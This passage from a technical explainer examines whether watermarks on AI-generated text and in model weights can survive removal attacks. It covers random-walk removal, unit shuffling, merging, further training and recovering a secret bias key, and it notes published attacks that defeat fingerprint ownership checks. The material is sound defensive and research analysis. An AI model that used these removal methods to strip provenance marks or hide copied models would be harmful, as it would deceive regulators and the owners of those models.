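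Under the code, a watermark should be "difficult" to separate from the content, but it need not resist every efficient attacker. Providers who prefer another technique can show that it works as well by using recognized benchmarks or, until those exist, their own documented tests. These tests can cover only a chosen set of changes, such as compression, cropping or a certain amount of rewording. The law and the code therefore call for a weak watermark that is still fairly robust.

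A provider whose mark fails against a random walk could also argue that resisting the attack was not "technically feasible". The impossibility theorem only partly supports that defense, because nobody has verified its conditions for real text. If the mark also failed against a simpler attack that other schemes survive, a regulator could still ask why.

### What weak watermarks are good for

Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks won't stop a determined attacker, but they list several uses that don't depend on doing so.

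One use for a weaker watermark is to keep machine-written text out of the data that developers use to train new models. Few people who post text online care whether a developer trains on it, so few will remove the mark to get past this filter. Detection errors also do little harm. Suppose a developer collects a million pages, 300,000 of them marked, and the detector catches 90% of the marked pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Discarding every flagged page cuts the marked share from 30% to about 4% and loses 7,000 unmarked pages. The filter doesn't address text from models without a watermark, and developers can filter out a competitor's text only if they have access to the competitor's detector.

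Another use is to make misinformation and cheating harder. Shehata and colleagues designed their watermark for "AI slop", the generated pictures that people post in bulk with little or no editing. It has to survive the compression that social networks apply to uploads, but not an expert's attempt to remove it. Sato and colleagues propose a weaker mark, which replaces ordinary spaces with a different space character that looks the same. Anyone who knows about it can remove it with a single search-and-replace, but they argue that most students don't know about such characters, and that catching one student would deter others. This protection would disappear once somebody published a free tool that cleans up the spaces. A mark in the choice of words would take more effort to remove, but it too becomes less useful as removal tools get easier to use.

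Weak watermarks can also help trace where a text or picture came from. If the false positive rate is low, finding the mark is good evidence that the content came from a certain model. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence of its origin, because the content may come from a person, an unmarked model, or somebody who removed the mark.

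## Does the argument extend to marks in a model's weights?

A company that publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can't rely on an ordinary green list to watermark the model's output. Green lists act as the model picks each word, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn them off. Developers have therefore tried to put marks in the weights. Some of these marks appear in everything the model writes, and the random-walk theorem covers them. Others identify the model without changing its ordinary answers, and nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for those. The proof extends to them in principle, but its conditions are much harder to meet for a whole model than for an essay.

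### Marks that show up in the output

Zhang and colleagues let a watermarking scheme read and change the model's weights, so their theorem applies however the signal is produced, as long as the detector looks for it in the model's outputs. Stable Signature, for example, puts the mark into the image generator itself, and their random walk raised its average p-value to just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

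Text schemes can do something similar. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses distillation, training a student model to imitate a watermarked one. The student trains on either the watermarked model's text or its next-word probabilities. After enough training, the student favors the green words on its own, and the usual detector works on its text. *OpenStamp* instead adds a fixed table of numbers to the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for every token. The added numbers group contexts by meaning and raise the logits of a different green list for each group, so a paraphrase tends to keep the same list.

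An attacker who wants one unmarked essay can run the walk on the text instead of the weights. But the theorem needs a detector with a known false positive rate, which *OpenStamp* doesn't provide. Its detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original, and the typical result for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

Removing the watermark from a text leaves the mark in the model's weights, so the attacker has to repeat the random walk for every new output. At five minutes per text, cleaning a million articles would take one computer about nine and a half years. An attacker who has the weights would rather remove the mark from the model once. The theorem doesn't cover that attack, because it applies only to changes made to outputs.

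A mark can also get into a model's weights through its training data. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its output watermark passes into other models trained on the marked text. A company could use this to detect that a competitor had trained a model on answers from the company's own model without permission.

### Marks that identify the model

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early way to hide a message in the parameters. The owner picks a layer, lists its parameters (or averages of them) as w_1 to w_M, and chooses a secret table X with one row for each bit of the message. Bit j is 1 if

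X_j1 · w_1 + X_j2 · w_2 + … + X_jM · w_M ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. To plant the message, the owner trains the model to minimize

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

Here E₀ measures mistakes on the model's real task, E_R measures how much the extracted bits differ from the message, and λ sets the balance between them. Only someone who can inspect the parameters can run this detector.

False alarms are easy to control. If the owner draws the entries of X independently from a bell curve centered on zero, each bit extracted from an unrelated model is a fair coin flip. With a 256-bit message, an unrelated model should match 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A detector that requires at least 160 matches would flag it about 4 times in 100,000. As with text watermarks, this probability is over the random choice of key, so it holds for every unrelated model.

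*Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a longer account of the method, explains why the message barely affects performance. A large network has more parameters than it needs, and many settings work almost equally well, so training can steer toward one that carries the message. A network with only one good setting couldn't carry a message, just as a prompt with only one good answer can't carry a watermark. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that the message hardly changed an image classifier's accuracy and held up well when researchers set some of the marked layer's parameters to zero.

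*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposes a mark that the owner can check without seeing the parameters. The owner trains the model to give preset answers to a few secret inputs, called triggers. According to *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), the owner only has to add a small set of such examples to the training data, and large networks have enough capacity to learn them. Suppose the owner of an image classifier with ten labels makes 100 abstract pictures and gives each a random label. An unrelated classifier should agree with about 10 of the labels, and the chance that it agrees with 30 or more is about 2 in 100 million. For a language model, a trigger might be an odd question that the model is trained to answer with a fixed, equally odd reply. Researchers often call such marks fingerprints.

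Zhang and colleagues mention both kinds of mark as related work but prove nothing about them, and their definitions fit neither. Their detector takes only a prompt and an answer as input, so it can't inspect parameters. It also has to recognize nearly every answer the model gives, whereas a trigger mark affects only the answers to a few secret prompts.

### The proof, translated

The attacker now holds a marked model and wants an unmarked one that works as well. What follows is an analysis of how the proof would apply, since there seems to be no published theorem to rely on. Its parts correspond like this:

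| Part of the proof | For outputs | For weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | An essay or picture | The full list of parameters |
| Quality oracle | A score for how well the output answers the prompt | A score on a set of tests |
| Perturbation oracle | Rewrites a few words | Adds a little noise, or trains briefly on new data |
| High-quality graph | Good answers, linked by single edits | Good models, linked by single changes |
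| False positive | The detector flags an innocent essay | The detector flags an independently trained model |

The attacker picks a passing score b before testing the marked model. At each step, the attacker changes the parameters at random, tests the new model, and keeps it if it scores at least b. A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so the number of possible models is finite. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(112 billion) possible settings.

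If the graph of passing models is irreducible and aperiodic, the walk settles into a stationary distribution π that depends only on the tests, the changes and b. Let W be a model drawn from π. Just as for outputs,

Pr[ Detect_k(W) = 1 ] = Σ_w π(w) · Pr_k[ Detect_k(w) = 1 ] ≤ ε_pos

This holds for hidden messages and for triggers, because in both cases the detector's verdict depends only on the parameters and the key. Provided the marked model passes the tests, the attack produces an unmarked model that also passes with probability at least

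1 − ε_pos − ε_dist − ε_short

The algebra is the same as before, so the argument extends to weights as long as an attacker could build the two oracles and the walk would mix in a reasonable time.

### Judging a whole model

A language model can judge an essay in about a second. To judge a model, the attacker has to run it on many questions, and small losses are hard to measure. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a test with 10,000 questions measures its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. Giving every version the same questions makes comparisons more precise, because most answers won't change. If two versions differ on 2% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points.

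If the attacker's computers can answer 100 questions per second, each step takes 100 seconds. A thousand steps then take a little over a day, and a million take more than three years. But the attacker has to do this only once, whereas a student who removes watermarks from essays needs a new walk for each one.

The skills that the tests leave out are a more serious problem. A model might still pass tests of math and reading after losing most of its Portuguese or its ability to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary quality measures can also miss such losses. *OpenStamp* cites a finding that perplexity doesn't reliably predict how much ability a model loses when it is watermarked, and therefore also checks its marked models on three benchmarks.

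A random walk makes the problem worse because it spreads out over all the models that pass the tests, so the original model's untested skills last only until the walk mixes. If many more of the passing models have bad Portuguese than good Portuguese, a long walk will almost certainly end at one with bad Portuguese.

The same gap in the tests lets the attacker erase secret triggers. The tests don't include the triggers, so a change that spoils the model's response to one can pass. But the tests don't select for such changes, so the response fades only as fast as random changes happen to disturb it.

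### An attacker who can't judge

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can't remove their mark from an open model without ruining the model. This doesn't contradict the translated argument, because they assume an attacker who knows too little about good text to judge which changes bring the model closer to the original.

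The scheme uses the biases in a model's last layer. A bias is a constant that the model adds to one token's logit in every context. The owner changes each bias by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation ε, and the list of these amounts, Δ, is the secret key. To check a suspect model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's and tests how closely the differences match Δ. To check a text, the owner adds up the values of Δ for each distinct token in it. Raising a token's bias by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged token by about 1.65, so text from a marked model contains more of the tokens whose biases were raised, and the sum tends to be positive.

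The proof measures damage by the distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones. It assumes that, as far as the attacker can tell, the original biases could lie in any direction from the marked ones. If there are n tokens, the mark moves the biases by a distance of about ε√n. An attacker who doesn't know the direction of the original biases has to move them by about εn/√(log n) to remove the mark, which is roughly 60 times as far for 50,000 tokens.

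Random guessing fails because there are so many directions. To measure the match with Δ, the detector multiplies each bias difference by the corresponding entry of Δ and adds up the results. With 50,000 tokens, a marked model scores about 50,000ε². Adding fresh noise twice as strong as the mark damages the model but typically changes the score by only about 450ε², up or down.

Now suppose the attacker also has the exact quality oracle from the random-walk theorem. In this setting, it gives the distance from any set of biases to the original. The attacker measures the distance D₀ for the marked model, raises bias i by an amount s, and measures again to get D_i. Then

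D_i² − D₀² = s² + 2s · Δ_i

This gives Δ_i, and 50,001 measurements give the whole key. The attacker then subtracts the key to recover the original model. A random walk would also remove the mark if it could mix. The judge limits the total distance from the original, so the walk can keep adding noise only if the mark shrinks.

No real test comes close to this oracle, since changing one bias among 50,000 would hardly affect a test score. The two proofs are compatible because the attacker has a perfect judge in one and almost no information about the original in the other. Christ and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, noting that an attacker who knows enough about good text could train a new model. They cite the random-walk theorem as a further reason to limit the attacker's knowledge.

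Real attackers are likely to know more than the proof assumes. They can compare the model's text with ordinary text to see which words it overuses. *OpenStamp* objects that the scheme favors the same tokens in every context, much like a fixed green list, which attackers can reconstruct. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer. The owner has to add them, and users can switch them off. *OpenMarkX* (2025) raises the same problem. These users know the original biases exactly, because they were all zero.

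Christ and colleagues also attacked the scheme in experiments with OPT-6.7B, a small open model. Another model graded the text out of 100, and unmarked text averaged about 60. When they added noise to the biases as strong as the mark, the detector still caught more than 80% of texts for ε of 0.6 or more. With ε = 1 and noise twice as strong as the mark, it caught at least half of the texts, and the quality score had already fallen to zero. These attacks added noise once and had no judge to reject bad results, so they don't show how well a random walk would remove the mark.

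The guarantee for text is also weak at practical lengths. With ε = 0.3, it becomes useful only for texts with at least about 125 distinct tokens, but most of the test responses, which were around 300 tokens long, had fewer than 100.

### How far can the parameters move?

Unguided noise is also a poor way to remove a message from the parameters. In the 256-bit example, suppose training has pushed each of the 256 sums about as far from zero as such sums typically are in an unmarked model. To bring the average number of matches down to 160, the attacker would have to add noise about three times as large as the parameters. That much noise would probably stop the model from working.

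However, some large changes are harmless. The order of the units in a network's hidden layer is arbitrary. If the attacker shuffles the units and moves their connections with them, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its parameters are in a different order. A layer with 4,096 units has about 10^13,019 possible orders. In the proof's terms, shuffling is a perturbation that always preserves quality and mixes over all these orders in one step.

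Shuffling can defeat a detector that reads the parameters by position. The owner can respond by matching the suspect model's units to the original's before reading the message. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds its mark from quantities that such rearrangements leave unchanged. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) argues that disguising a network's structure doesn't have to defeat a mark permanently.

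These symmetries also affect connectivity. An attacker who only makes small changes to the weights may have no good route from one order of the units to another, so the passing models could form a huge number of separate islands. The union bound for essays showed that islands do little harm to the attack if there are few of them compared with 1/ε_pos. With 10^13,019 islands, that bound no longer helps the attacker, so the random changes should include shuffles of the units.

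The walk must also be able to move between models that do the task in different ways. Researchers who study this question, known as mode connectivity, have found paths between separately trained image classifiers along which the error hardly rises. The paths often have to curve, although reordering one network's units to match the other's can make a straight path work. These results support the assumption that the graph is connected, at least for those networks, but they don't show that a random walk would find the paths.

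For language models, merging experiments give some indirect evidence. Merging combines the parameters of two models into one new model. Gloaguen and colleagues merged marked versions of Llama-2-7B with the unmarked original in different proportions, on a scale where 0 is the marked model and 1 is the original. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Position between the two models | Distilled green list: detected | Perplexity | Added biases: detected | Perplexity |
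|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 6.6 | 98% | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 8.8 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 7.6 | 98% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.7 | 93% | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 7.1 | 83% | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 7.1 | 35% | 6.8 |

For the added biases, perplexity stays about level or improves along the whole route. The mark fades slowly because the halfway model still has 71% of the added noise. For the distilled green list, perplexity first rises from 6.6 to 8.8, so a walk with a strict quality bar might not be able to start along this route. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences may be due to chance.

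By this rough measure, there seem to be acceptable models between the marked and unmarked versions. But the two versions share nearly all of their training, so this is little evidence about models that different companies trained separately. An attacker without the original also doesn't know which direction to take. A random walk in billions of dimensions has almost no chance of following one particular line, and it needs many good routes to mix quickly.

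### What full mixing would erase

If a walk did mix fully, its final model would depend only on the tests and the kind of changes the attacker used, and would keep nothing from the copied model beyond what the tests require. If the changes were random noise, the attacker would have to get all the model's knowledge from the judge, whose pass-or-fail verdicts each provide at most one bit of information. If the changes were short rounds of training, the model would contain what it had learned from the new data. In either case, the attacker would have come close to training a new model. An attacker with enough data and computing power to do that has little need for the copy, except as a starting point that already passes the tests.

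Removing a particular mark can take much less. If the owner put it in a single layer, the attacker could in principle erase and retrain that layer and keep the rest. *OpenStamp* tested this on its own mark by resetting the last layer and retraining only that layer. The marked model had a perplexity of 15.1. After 80 million tokens of retraining, the reset model's perplexity was 78,529, and after 800 million it was still 352. Recovering the original perplexity would therefore take more than 800 million tokens even for one layer, although the experiment doesn't show how many more.

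The attacker could also train a fresh network to imitate the marked model. This removes any message stored in the old parameters, because the new parameters have no connection with them. But the attack can fail if the weight mark puts a watermark in the model's text, because the new network may learn that watermark, as the results of Sander and colleagues suggest.

Full mixing may matter more for model ownership than for essays. A student whose essay has lost its green words can escape a green-list detector even if the essay is still easy to trace to the original. But a model's owner keeps the original weights and wants to prove that somebody copied them. An owner who can also get the suspect's weights could compare the two sets and may not need a planted mark.

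The random numbers at the start of training can take the place of a secret key. If separate training runs produce uncorrelated parameters, the measured correlation between two unrelated 7-billion-parameter models should be within a few hundred-thousandths of zero. A correlation of 0.001 would be more than 80 standard deviations away. A thief could therefore erase a planted message and still leave clear evidence of copying, provided the owner can undo any shuffling of the model's units.

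The owner can't make this comparison if the thief keeps the weights private and sells only access to the model. The owner then has to rely on the model's answers, which is the case triggers are meant for.

### Which marks survive further training?

People who download open models often compress them, train them further or merge them with other models, usually without trying to remove a mark. Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well several output marks survive such changes. GaussMark, in the last column, adds random noise to some of the model's existing weights. The detector again flags 5% of unmarked texts.

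| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Added biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 100% | – | 97% |
| Halfway merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of training on math | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |

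Compression and pruning methods are designed to preserve the model's behavior, so they also preserve the mark. Training on ordinary web text instead teaches the model to choose words without the mark's bias, so it removes marks in word choice much more efficiently than random noise does. It also didn't make the text worse as measured by perplexity in the study, which fell from 6.6 to 5.5 for the distilled green list.

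An attacker can weaken a mark in the weights without a long random walk or anything close to full mixing. In the tests of *OpenStamp*, all four marks, including its own, weakened during training on about 60 million tokens, which is 0.003% of the roughly two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2. The attack used a lighter form of training that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

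Marks last longer on subjects that the new training doesn't cover. *OpenStamp* trained marked models to follow instructions and then set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. On news-like text, the detector still caught 95% of texts with the distilled green list and 100% of texts with *OpenStamp*'s own mark. On answers to instructions, it caught 9% and 70%.

Owners can make a mark last longer by training it in more thoroughly. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with the small model GPT-2, using about 9 billion tokens of distillation instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of math training, the detector caught 81% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the usual amount. When they distilled the mark into a new model from the start, the detector caught 91%. The gains were smaller after training on web text: detection rose from 47% to between 57% and 63%.

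Training can also make a mark more robust to a specific change. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) temporarily merge the model with its unmarked original at every training step, and train it so that the merged version also carries the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The mark also remained detectable after merging with methods that the training hadn't used.

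After further training, detection still fell from about 98% to an average of between 15% and 25% in the subject of that training, and to between 28% and 40% in other subjects. Merging several versions of the same marked model recovered some of the loss, because every version still carried part of the mark.

For secret triggers, the results depend heavily on the scheme:

- In *DNF* (2026), one scheme's triggers stopped working completely after two further rounds of training, while another's, based on rare tokens, still worked every time.
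- *ForgetMark* (2026) presents a mark that resists merging but gradually fades as training continues.
- In *CTCC* (2025), a scheme that held up fairly well under merging and further training did poorly when the testers removed some of the model's weights.

Studies can also disagree about the same type of mark. *DNF* reports that rare-token triggers are highly robust to merging, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased what appears to be the same scheme. The two papers used different base models, which may explain the difference. *KinGuard* also reports that its own mark stayed close to 100% in all its merging tests. Papers that introduce a new mark often report that it beats older ones, so independent tests would be more convincing.

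Most of these tests use changes that an ordinary user might make. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) instead considered a dishonest company that runs a copied model and tries to avoid identification. They designed attacks around the weaknesses of ten recent fingerprinting schemes. The attacks completely defeated the ownership checks of all ten while leaving the models highly useful.
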